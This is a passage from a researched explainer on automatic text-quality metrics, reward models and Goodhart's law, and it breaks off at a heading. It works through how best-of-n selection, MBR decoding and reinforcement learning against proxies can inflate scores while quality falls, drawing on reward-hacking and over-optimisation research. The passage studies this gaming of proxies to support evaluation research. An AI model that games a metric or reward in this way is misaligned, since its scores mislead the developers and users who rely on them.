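# What happens when automatic metrics become optimisation targets, and which safeguards help

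## What are automatic metrics, and how do they become targets?

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of a text without a human reading it. Researchers came to rely on these programs in the early 2000s to compare machine translation systems, and later extended them to summaries, image captions, dialogue and most other kinds of machine-written text. Because scores are almost free and instant, developers soon found other uses for them. They train systems to raise the score, discard training data that scores badly, and use the score to choose among several drafts of the same text. When developers use a metric in these ways, the score tends to rise faster than the quality it is meant to measure, and sometimes quality falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics about measures that become targets.

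### Human ratings and what they cost

Skilled readers ultimately judge whether a translation is good. Machine translation researchers have two established protocols for collecting these judgements. A higher score means a better translation in one protocol and a worse translation in the other.

The older protocol is MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out a scoring scheme for it that later work has largely followed. A professional translator reads each segment (a sentence or short paragraph) in the context of its document, marks each error, and gives it a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation slip 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. A segment with one mistranslated word that changes the meaning and two clumsy phrases scores 7. Raters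 mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. Some papers write MQM penalties as negative numbers, so higher is better. Recent campaigns with longer segments have dropped the cap of 25.

ESA, or Error Span Annotation, is a cheaper, related method. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked raters to mark major and minor errors without categorising them, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, where higher is better. One rater gave 70 to a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the verb for entering data. ESA includes an overall score because error penalties add up with length, so a text repeated twice has twice the errors even though the translation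 is no worse.

Both protocols are slow. In the same study, which covered English to German, the typical annotator needed 49 seconds per segment for MQM and 34 for ESA, and the MQM specialists earned twice the hourly wage. The team re-annotated part of the data from a competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The full data had 13 translations of each of 557 segments, so at that MQM speed a single pass would take nearly a hundred hours of specialist time for one language pair. WMT has grown since. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 annotation items, covering 48 systems, in the 2026 human evaluation.

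Better design saves some of this time. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, showed professional translators three translations side by side instead of one, and the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Disagreement also fell, but two annotators who scored the same translation still differed by an average of 17 points out of 100. Crowd workers are cheaper, but their ratings correlated poorly with those of professionals using MQM in the study by Freitag and colleagues. A trustworthy comparison therefore needs many ratings from expensive professionals. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, point out that new models now appear monthly, too fast for regular human studies. A developer who wants a score for every output during training cannot use human raters.

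### Counting shared words

The classic substitute is BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which researchers at IBM published in 2002. It is a word-overlap metric that compares a system's output with a reference, which is a human-written translation of the same source, and counts the n-grams they share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a unigram is one word and a bigram is two.

The formula has three parts. The first is the clipped precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Clipping means that an n-gram earns credit no more often than the reference contains it; without that rule an output consisting only of the word "the" could reach perfect unigram precision. The second part is the geometric mean of these precisions, usually for n from 1 to 4. The third is a brevity penalty, BP, because a system could otherwise get high precision by producing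 a few safe words and stopping. For a single reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

where c is the length of the output in words and r the length of the reference.

A version with only unigrams and bigrams can be worked out by hand. Suppose the reference is "the drug did not reduce the pain in most patients" and the output is "the drug did not ease the pain of the patients", each ten words long. Seven of the output's words match: "drug", "did", "not", "pain", "patients", and "the" twice. The output contains "the" three times but the reference only twice, so clipping discards the third, and p₁ is 7/10. Four of the output's nine bigrams match ("the drug", "drug did", "did not", "the pain"), so p₂ is 4/9. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1 and the score is the square root of 7/10 × 4/9, or about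 0.56. The table adds two more outputs for the same reference.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | BP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug did not ease the pain of the patients | 7/10 | 4/9 | 1 | 0.56 |
| the medicine left most patients in as much pain as before | 5/11 | 1/10 | 1 | 0.21 |
| the drug did reduce the pain in most patients | 9/9 | 7/8 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The second output means the same as the reference and gets the lowest score. The third reports the opposite medical result and gets the highest, because leaving out "not" produces only one unmatched bigram and a small penalty for length. In practice, BLEU software adds up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, which evens out much of the chance variation in single-sentence scores. But it still counts the same things, so an error that affects few words still lowers the score only slightly.

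Other word-overlap metrics count overlap differently. ChrF matches runs of characters, which suits languages with many word endings better. ROUGE, the Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, is the usual choice for summaries; its basic form measures how much of the reference appears in the output. These metrics are old but still in use. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) found ROUGE in 74 of the 113 studies it reviewed and BLEU in 60.

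All of them also inherit the faults of the reference. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, checked how the human reference ranked when WMT's MQM raters judged it alongside machine translations. It came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. The raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. A system can therefore lose points for translating better than its reference. References are also becoming less purely human. WMT (2026) announced that any references in its 2026 metrics task would be machine output that people had corrected, or that people or software had selected.

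### Metrics that learn from human judgement

A learned metric predicts how people would rate a translation instead of counting matches. Its makers take a neural network already trained on text in many languages and train it further on translations that people have rated, until its output comes close to the human scores. The best known is COMET. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes the standard version as taking in the source text, the system's output and a reference, and returning an estimate of the human rating. Such a network can in principle match "left most patients in as much pain as before" with "did not reduce the pain", because it compares learned representations of meaning rather than spellings.

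Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation from the source text alone, without a reference. It can run on any text, including text that no human has ever translated, so it is much more convenient for steering a system. MetricX, a learned metric from Google, works with or without a reference. Its 2025 version started from a language model with 12 billion parameters, which Juraska and colleagues trained on a mixture of ratings from earlier WMT competitions. They added synthetic bad examples, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because the real data contained too few of them. This illustrates a general weakness of learned metrics, which are least reliable on kinds of text that their training ratings hardly covered. COMET scores rise with quality, whereas MetricX scores are usually predicted penalties modelled on MQM, so lower is better.

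An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. It needs no special training on ratings. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced GEMBA, an early judge for translation. One of its prompts, reproduced in *When LLMs Struggle* (2025), asks for a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar". GEMBA worked only with GPT-3.5 and larger models, but with those it ranked whole systems more accurately than any metric in the 2022 WMT comparison. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking systems in the 2025 round, but established reference-based metrics still beat them on individual segments. Newer judges work through a written rubric. *Hy-MT3* (2026)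 describes one that placed ahead of seven of the ten human annotators in its makers' own test on 651 translations between Chinese and English.

Reward models come from a different line of research. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, ask people which they prefer, and train a network to give the preferred answer the higher score. They then use that score to train another model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and metrics do the same job, since both take in a text and return a number meant to agree with human judgement. The main difference is that a metric usually covers one task, while a reward model has to cover everything a chatbot might do, including when to refuse. Gehrmann tested the overlap by running a three-year-old QE metric on a reward-model benchmark, where the task was to pick the translation that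 people had rated higher. On the hard cases from English into Chinese, the metric was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. From Chinese into English, it was right 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o.

### Four routes from measure to target

A metric does no harm to the texts it scores unless someone acts on the scores. It becomes a target when people use its scores to decide which texts or systems to keep. This happens in four ways.

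The most direct way is to use the metric as a training reward. In ordinary training, a text-generating model sees the correct beginning of a sentence and learns to predict the next word. This procedure never scores a whole text, although developers later evaluate whole texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete text, the metric scores it, and an update makes the word choices in high-scoring texts more probable and those in low-scoring texts less so. Over many thousands of rounds, the model shifts towards whatever the metric scores highly. Gehrmann traces the practice to the mid-2010s, when researchers trained translation, captioning and summarisation systems on word-overlap scores, and sometimes got clumsy text that scored well. Learned metrics have also been used as rewards. BLEURT appeared in 2020 as a way of evaluating text, and by 2021 another team was testing it as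 a reward. Developers also use metrics indirectly, to produce the examples from which a reward model learns.

Filtering training data is a less visible way of optimising for a metric. Translation systems learn from huge collections of sentence pairs, many of them gathered from the web and many of them wrong. A developer can score every pair with a QE metric, or a similar tool, and drop those below a threshold. The system never receives a score, but it learns only from the pairs that remain, so consistent errors in the filter leave gaps in what it learns. Filters and metrics overlap. For one of its 2026 evaluation tasks, WMT (2026) suggested that entrants adapt the data-filtering tools Bicleaner and Zipporah to judge translations, and listed AI judges as another option.

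The third route leaves the model alone and applies the metric to its outputs. The plain way to produce a text is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) each time, with no metric involved. The alternative is to sample several candidates and let a metric select one. Suppose a system has to translate the German "Der Zug hat Verspätung", which means that the train is delayed, and produces three candidates:

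- A: "the train is late"
- B: "the train is running late"
- C: "the train was cancelled"

Best-of-n selection scores each candidate separately and returns the one with the highest score. If a QE metric gives A 0.86, B 0.83 and C 0.88 (invented figures), the system returns C, even though C is wrong. Whenever the metric overrates a bad candidate enough to rank it first, the system outputs that candidate, and generating more candidates creates more chances for this to happen.

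Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scores each candidate relative to the others, which it uses in place of the missing reference, and keeps the one most similar to the rest on average. A simple measure of similarity is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences. A and B share four words and have nine in total, so their similarity is 0.89. The similarity is 0.50 for A and C, and 0.44 for B and C. The averages are then 0.69 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.47 for C, so MBR keeps A. Because MBR favours candidates that resemble the others, it rejects outliers such as C but offers no protection against a mistake that most of the candidates share.

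Real systems run these procedures with learned metrics and many more candidates. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 candidates per sentence. At that size, best-of-n requires 128 scores, while MBR requires about 16,000 comparisons because it compares every candidate with every other. The number of candidates is one measure of optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system has been pushed towards a high score. In training, the number of update steps measures the same thing.

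In the fourth route, people apply the optimisation pressure. A team tries twenty variants of a system and publishes the one with the best score. Reviewers compare that score with earlier ones, and other teams build on the winner. Over years, this process selects for high scores even though no algorithm maximises the metric. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% used BLEU and 74.3% used it with no other metric or human evaluation. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics in that decade, but 89% of them never appeared in another translation paper at the conferences surveyed.

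Researchers relied heavily on BLEU scores, but the scores could change even when the translation did not. Marie and colleagues took one Chinese–English system's output and changed only how the software split words and treated punctuation, in both the output and the reference. The BLEU score rose from 36.6 to 39.5. They note that in most papers, a difference of 1.1 points would be taken as significant evidence of a better system. Yet in the 2020 Japanese–English competition, one system led on BLEU by exactly 1.1 points and human raters ranked another system first.

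Evaluation habits have since changed, but older metrics remain common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, and BLEU still appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers. The use of AI judges rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. More researchers are thus choosing methods by AI judges' scores, but only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their AI judge against human ratings.

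A team can take several routes at once with the same metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the main translation competition, warns that its ranking, which is based on automatic scores, may favour entrants who used QE selection or MBR. The organisers planned not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking for 2026 (WMT, 2026).

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

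In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a paper about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. His example was school tests, whose scores are informative under ordinary teaching but become misleading when teachers teach to the test. The distortion matters for machine-written text because using a metric to reward a system or select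 its outputs changes the texts as well as what their scores mean. None of the three formulations specifies how soon or by how much the link between score and quality weakens, which depends on the statistics of the metric's errors and on how strongly the system is optimised for the metric.

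## Why does optimising a metric weaken its link to quality?

A text can get a high score because it is good or because the metric overrates it. Picking the highest-scoring texts favours both kinds, so the chosen texts tend to be worse than their scores suggest. The size of the metric's errors and which texts they affect determine whether this only makes the scores too high or also makes the output worse.

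### When the errors are ordinary noise

Split a metric's score into two parts:

metric = quality + error

Suppose that quality and error vary independently across outputs, and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and variances σq² and σe². The developer wants to know the expected quality of an output that scored m.

Let k = σq²/(σq² + σe²), the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. Now take the difference D = quality − k × metric. Its covariance with the metric is σq² − k(σq² + σe²), which is zero. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so D averages zero at every score. The expected quality at score m is therefore k × m:

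E[quality | metric = m] = m·σq²/(σq² + σe²)

If both variances are 1, k is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.508, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55 on average. Half of that, about 1.77, is quality and the rest is error. Selecting with a perfect metric would give an average quality of 2.51.

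*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item. The curse does limited harm here because quality lags behind the score but does not fall. With 1,000 candidates, the winner scores about 4.58 and has a quality of 2.29. A developer who faces only this kind of error should still take the top candidate, but expect its quality to be lower than its score.

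### When a few outputs fool the metric

Now suppose one output in 1,000 is defective, with a quality of −5 and a metric score of +6. It might be a fluent translation of the wrong sentence. All other outputs are as before. An ordinary output scores above 6 only about once in 90,000 times, so a defective candidate is selected nearly every time it appears.

The chance that n candidates include no defect is 0.999ⁿ. The expected quality of the winner is then approximately

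0.999ⁿ × (quality of the best ordinary candidate) + (1 − 0.999ⁿ) × (−5)

For n = 100, this gives 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 5, or about 1.13. The same steps give the other rows of the table, and using scores instead of qualities gives the last column.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of a defect among them | Winner's quality if there is none | Expected quality | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.03 | 2.21 |
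| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.13 | 3.78 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −2.3 | 5.48 |

Expected quality peaks at about 1.27, near n = 40. By about n = 350 the selected output is worse than one picked at random. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would not notice the decline in quality.

The defect does little harm at n = 10 because ten candidates rarely include an affected output. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove this more generally. If a fault affects only the top fraction δ of a metric's scores, it can change the selected output's expected quality by at most n × δ times the range of possible quality. A fault in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

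### Four mechanisms

Noise and rare defects are two of several reasons a metric can fail under optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They expand on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise in the metric. Suppose a developer generates 100 translations of a sentence and keeps the one with the best QE score. That translation is probably better than a typical candidate, but not as good as its score suggests. This happens with any imperfect metric. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing the top-scoring option anyway and estimating its true value with a second metric whose errors are independent of the first's. In practice, though, two metrics often share errors.

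Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the relation between metric and quality no longer holds. If people rated answers of 20 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer ones, a reward model trained on those ratings may give its highest scores to answers of 2,000 words, which no rater saw. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and cautions that extremal failures often come with little or no warning. The defective outputs above also give little warning, since at n = 10 the results look almost exactly like those of the harmless case.

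Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric correlates with quality but does not cause it. Good news summaries tend to mention the same people and places as the reference, because both cover the main events. Adding a list of those names to a bad summary raises its ROUGE score without making it a better summary. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that this problem disappears if people only select among existing cases and do not intervene to change their scores. By that reasoning, best-of-n selection from an unchanged system avoids the problem, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a system to add the names.

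In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from those of the metric's user exploits the metric. For example, if a client pays a translation agency according to a QE score, the agency might learn which phrasings the metric overrates and deliver those. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives the cobra effect, after a story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. An adversary searches for faults deliberately, so it can exploit a defect that random sampling would find only once in a million outputs.

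These mechanisms often occur together. A reward model may score long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long (the causal mechanism). Training against this model may then produce answers far longer than any in its training data (the extremal mechanism).

### When large errors erase the gain

Quality can also stop improving without any special class of defects, if very large errors are common enough. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, which determines how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

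An output that scores 6 could have a quality of 3 and an error of 3, or an average quality of 0 and an error of 6. If quality and error are both normally distributed with variance 1, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely, so a high score is good evidence of quality. If the error instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, the error of 6 is about eight times as likely as the even split. At still higher scores, a large error becomes an even more likely explanation relative to an even split, until a record score is almost no evidence of quality.

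Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. They consider outputs that score above a threshold and raise the threshold without limit. Suppose the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of these outputs returns to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, expected quality grows without limit.

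They also examine a common precaution in reinforcement learning, which is to penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Developers often measure this distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then raise its average reward without limit by very rarely producing an enormously overrated output, while its behaviour barely changes and its average quality stays about the same.

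Gui and colleagues worked out the effects of best-of-n selection when quality has a fixed maximum. The first three rows of the table apply when errors are independent of quality.

| Distribution of errors | Quality of the selected output as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with tails that shrink exponentially | Levels off above the average |
| Student's t and other heavy-tailed distributions | Rises, then returns to the average |
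| Normal, with the widest spread on bad outputs | Can end below the average |

The last row matters most in practice because it involves no heavy tails. If a metric is most erratic on bad outputs, those outputs eventually get the highest scores and are selected. Learned metrics could easily have this weakness, since their training ratings contain few very bad texts. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a metric is useless for the true goal, from strong Goodhart's law, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal determines which one applies.

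There is little evidence for heavy tails in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues looked at the rewards that two open models gave to tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A system that used the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.03, while increasing KL divergence by more than 13 units.

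Yet experiments had already shown quality falling under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality, and they give an example in which this dependence can make quality fall even though the errors have light tails. In the example, quality has a standard normal distribution. The metric scores outputs of quality between −1 and 1 with normally distributed errors of variance 4, and scores all others without error. It is unbiased at every level of quality. But almost all the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so strong selection brings expected quality back to zero.

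### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had shown the fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their experiment used reward models, which, as Gehrmann argues, do much the same job as metrics. Human ratings at many levels of optimisation pressure would have cost too much, so the team at OpenAI replaced the raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to score pairs of answers written by a language model, and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. On 100,000 of these comparisons they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

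They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of candidates: it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. That comes to about 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Two formulas fitted the average gain R in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

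The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. In both formulas, α governs the initial rise and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. For best-of-n, a peak at d = 2 would correspond to roughly 150 candidates, and one at d = 3 to about 22,000.

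The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results beyond that range, at up to 60,000 candidates. The formula also fits the noise model above. With normal errors, the score and quality of the best candidate both grow roughly in proportion to d, which corresponds to the α term alone. The β term measures the departure from that straight line, which the team attributes mainly to extremal Goodhart.

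Larger proxies were safer to optimise. As their size increased, β fell smoothly for both methods and the best attainable gold score rose. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence acted like stopping early and did not improve the best trade-off between gold score and KL divergence, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so d cannot be used to compare the two methods.

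One riddle from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 candidates, it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000, it chose a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. Gold scores on a single question can fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages. The gold model also rated the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. The curves therefore show the loss of quality as scored by another reward model, and human ratings might have peaked at different points.

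### What later work has confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the general shape of the curve is better established than its exact formula.

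Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model design in 2025 with open models and found the same pattern in some runs, while in others the proxy was misleading from the start. They also state a theorem that, under best-of-n, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues reach a more cautious result, based on a curve of average quality against score rank for all outputs. The quality of the best-of-n winner can change direction no more often than this curve does, so a single peak is guaranteed only if the curve itself has one.

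A simple case shows that the condition is needed. Suppose that outputs in the lower half of the ranking are bad, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good, those between the 99th and 99.99th are bad, and those above the 99.99th are good. The top-ranked output then has a 49% chance of being good with one candidate, 90% with ten, 10% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 100,000. A developer who stops at the first peak will usually be right, but the mathematics does not rule out a later recovery or a second fall in quality.

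Stopping at the peak requires some measurement of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues propose calibrating once: a more trustworthy judge scores a sample of outputs, and the developer computes the number of candidates, n, at which adding more stops helping. In one simulation, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of its scores. Beyond about 50 candidates, a tuned, softer selection rule achieved a true reward 10% higher than plain best-of-n.

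The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They prove that, when quality is normally distributed, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. As long as K is the smaller quantity, more optimisation brings more quality. Once K exceeds log M, the proxy has no more information to offer, and further optimisation risks over-optimisation. A developer who collects more comparisons can thus afford to push harder.

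They tested how the peak gain depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, while M and √M fitted much worse. The returns are small either way, since this 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only about 40%. The study used a model in place of human raters, so nobody has yet tested the rule against human preferences.

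### Why a high correlation does not certify a metric

Developers usually validate a metric by its correlation with human ratings on ordinary outputs, but a metric that passes this test can still fail when a system is optimised for it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines reward hacking as occurring when a system is optimised for a proxy that correlates with true reward on a base system's outputs, but ends up with lower true reward than the base system.

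The example with defective outputs meets both conditions. The correlation between metric and quality is 0.67 across all outputs, compared with 0.71 if none were defective. Few developers would worry about that difference, yet selecting from 1,000 candidates by the metric gives an expected quality of −2.3. Developers are also likely to miss the problem in a validation set, since 500 randomly chosen outputs have a 61% chance of containing no defect.

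Even without defects, the overall correlation between score and quality is the wrong number for predicting the results of selection. In the ordinary-noise model it is 0.71, but among the 1% of outputs with the highest scores it is only about 0.30. A strongly optimised system chooses among these top outputs. With 64 candidates, the highest-scoring one comes from the top 1% of the score distribution nearly half the time.

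In a simulation by Gui and colleagues where errors were largest on bad outputs, one metric ordered 83% of pairs correctly, but selecting outputs by their scores still failed. Real reward models did better in their tests. Across 13 models and five tasks with checkable answers, the top-scoring outputs were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting n, the number of candidates, would help almost as well as a special test of the top scores did. A low correlation is therefore a useful warning. But those pools held only 32 answers per prompt, and a metric that works at n = 32 may fail at n = 1,000.

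Reinforcement learning is harder to check than best-of-n selection because it changes what the system writes. Best-of-n selection chooses among texts the system already produces, so raters could in principle find the faults by examining enough top-scoring candidates. After training, a kind of text that was almost absent when raters scored the original outputs may become common. The original correlation does not cover such texts, so raters have to judge the trained system's own outputs.

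## What happened when systems were trained on word-overlap scores?

Developers began tuning translation systems to raise BLEU in 2003, a year after IBM published the metric. Over the next fifteen years, researchers used increasingly strong optimisation methods to train translation, summarisation and captioning systems on word-overlap scores. The scores almost always rose, but only some teams also asked people to rate the output. Those ratings ranged from a clear improvement to a sharp loss of readability.

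### Choosing a few weights by BLEU

The statistical translation systems of the early 2000s built translations from short phrases learned from existing human translations, and ranked the candidates by a weighted sum of features. One feature might measure how well the phrases matched the source, and another how natural the result was as English. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a method that chooses the weights that give the best score on the evaluation metric.

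The method adjusts one weight at a time. In an invented example, the translation feature has weight 1, the fluency feature has weight w, and the system has three candidate translations of a sentence.

| Candidate | Translation feature | Fluency feature | Total | Ranked first when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −6 | −2 − 6w | w is below 0.67 |
| B | −4 | −3 | −4 − 3w | w is between 0.67 and 3 |
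| C | −7 | −2 | −7 − 2w | w is above 3 |

The system's choice changes only at 0.67 and at 3, so the developer need only count matching words once for each range of w. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) describes how the procedure combines these ranges across all sentences in a tuning set and picks the value of w with the best overall score. The system then produces new candidates with the new weights, and the process repeats.

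This method put little optimisation pressure on a system because it could tune only a few weights, and every output was still a candidate that the system's own features had ranked highly. As systems grew to hundreds or thousands of features, developers turned to other tuning methods, and one of these exposed a fault in the target.

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, studied pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), which learns weights that rank better-scoring candidates above worse ones. Systems tuned with PRO produced overly short translations. Minimum error rate training also optimised BLEU but generally did not have this problem. Most of the difference came from the version of BLEU each method used.

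BLEU scores a whole test set, but PRO needs a score for each sentence. On a single sentence, ordinary BLEU is zero unless some run of four words matches the reference. PRO therefore used a variant called BLEU+1, which adds one to both the number of matching n-grams and the total number of n-grams but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. If the reference is "the train is late", the fragment "the train" scores zero on ordinary BLEU but 0.37 on BLEU+1, because its precision is perfect and its brevity penalty is 0.37. One of the team's repairs also adds one to the reference length, which lowers the fragment's score to 0.22.

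Scoring sentences separately added to the problem, because a long sentence could not offset short ones in the score. When Nakov and colleagues gave PRO a version of BLEU that took other sentences into account, it produced translations of the right length. Their fixes raised BLEU on two Arabic–English test sets by up to 0.65 and 0.37 points. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) report that PRO could also produce "pathologically long translations".

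### Where BLEU and human raters disagreed

It was hard to tell whether a gain in BLEU reflected better translation. An early sign of this problem came from the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) examined seven of its Arabic–English entries. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in ratings of adequacy, which is how much of the meaning a translation conveys, across all seven entries, but 87% when that entry was excluded.

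The exceptional entry was only partly automatic. English speakers with no access to the Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. In one sentence about an Iranian minister and a conference, the reference used "would boycott" and the edited translation used "will not attend", which earned no credit for the verb. The edited translation matched 24 words of the references, while a garbled translation by the system that ranked second on BLEU matched 27. The judges gave the edited version 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, and the garbled one 3 and 2.

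The other six entries were all statistical systems trained on the same data, and most had been tuned for BLEU using minimum error rate training. Their high scores relative to the edited entry could mean that tuning had raised BLEU without raising quality, or that human editors choose words that match references less often. The comparison cannot establish which explanation is right, but it does show that BLEU ranked similar systems much more accurately than dissimilar ones. In another comparison, BLEU also underrated Systran, a rule-based system.

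Callison-Burch and colleagues also showed that BLEU can fail to penalise scrambled word order. They cut an 18-token machine translation wherever two neighbouring words did not match a reference, then shuffled the pieces. One result began "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm to the American plane" and had exactly the same score as the original. A translation with k tokens and b matching bigrams has at least (k − b)! arrangements like this. That is 8!, or 40,320, for this sentence, and more than 10⁷³ for some translations in the evaluation.

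Statistical systems rarely produced such scrambled sentences because their fluency features ranked those sentences low. BLEU did not penalise the scrambling. This flaw became more important once developers could use a metric to retrain a whole model rather than a few weights.

### Google's experiment with reinforcement learning

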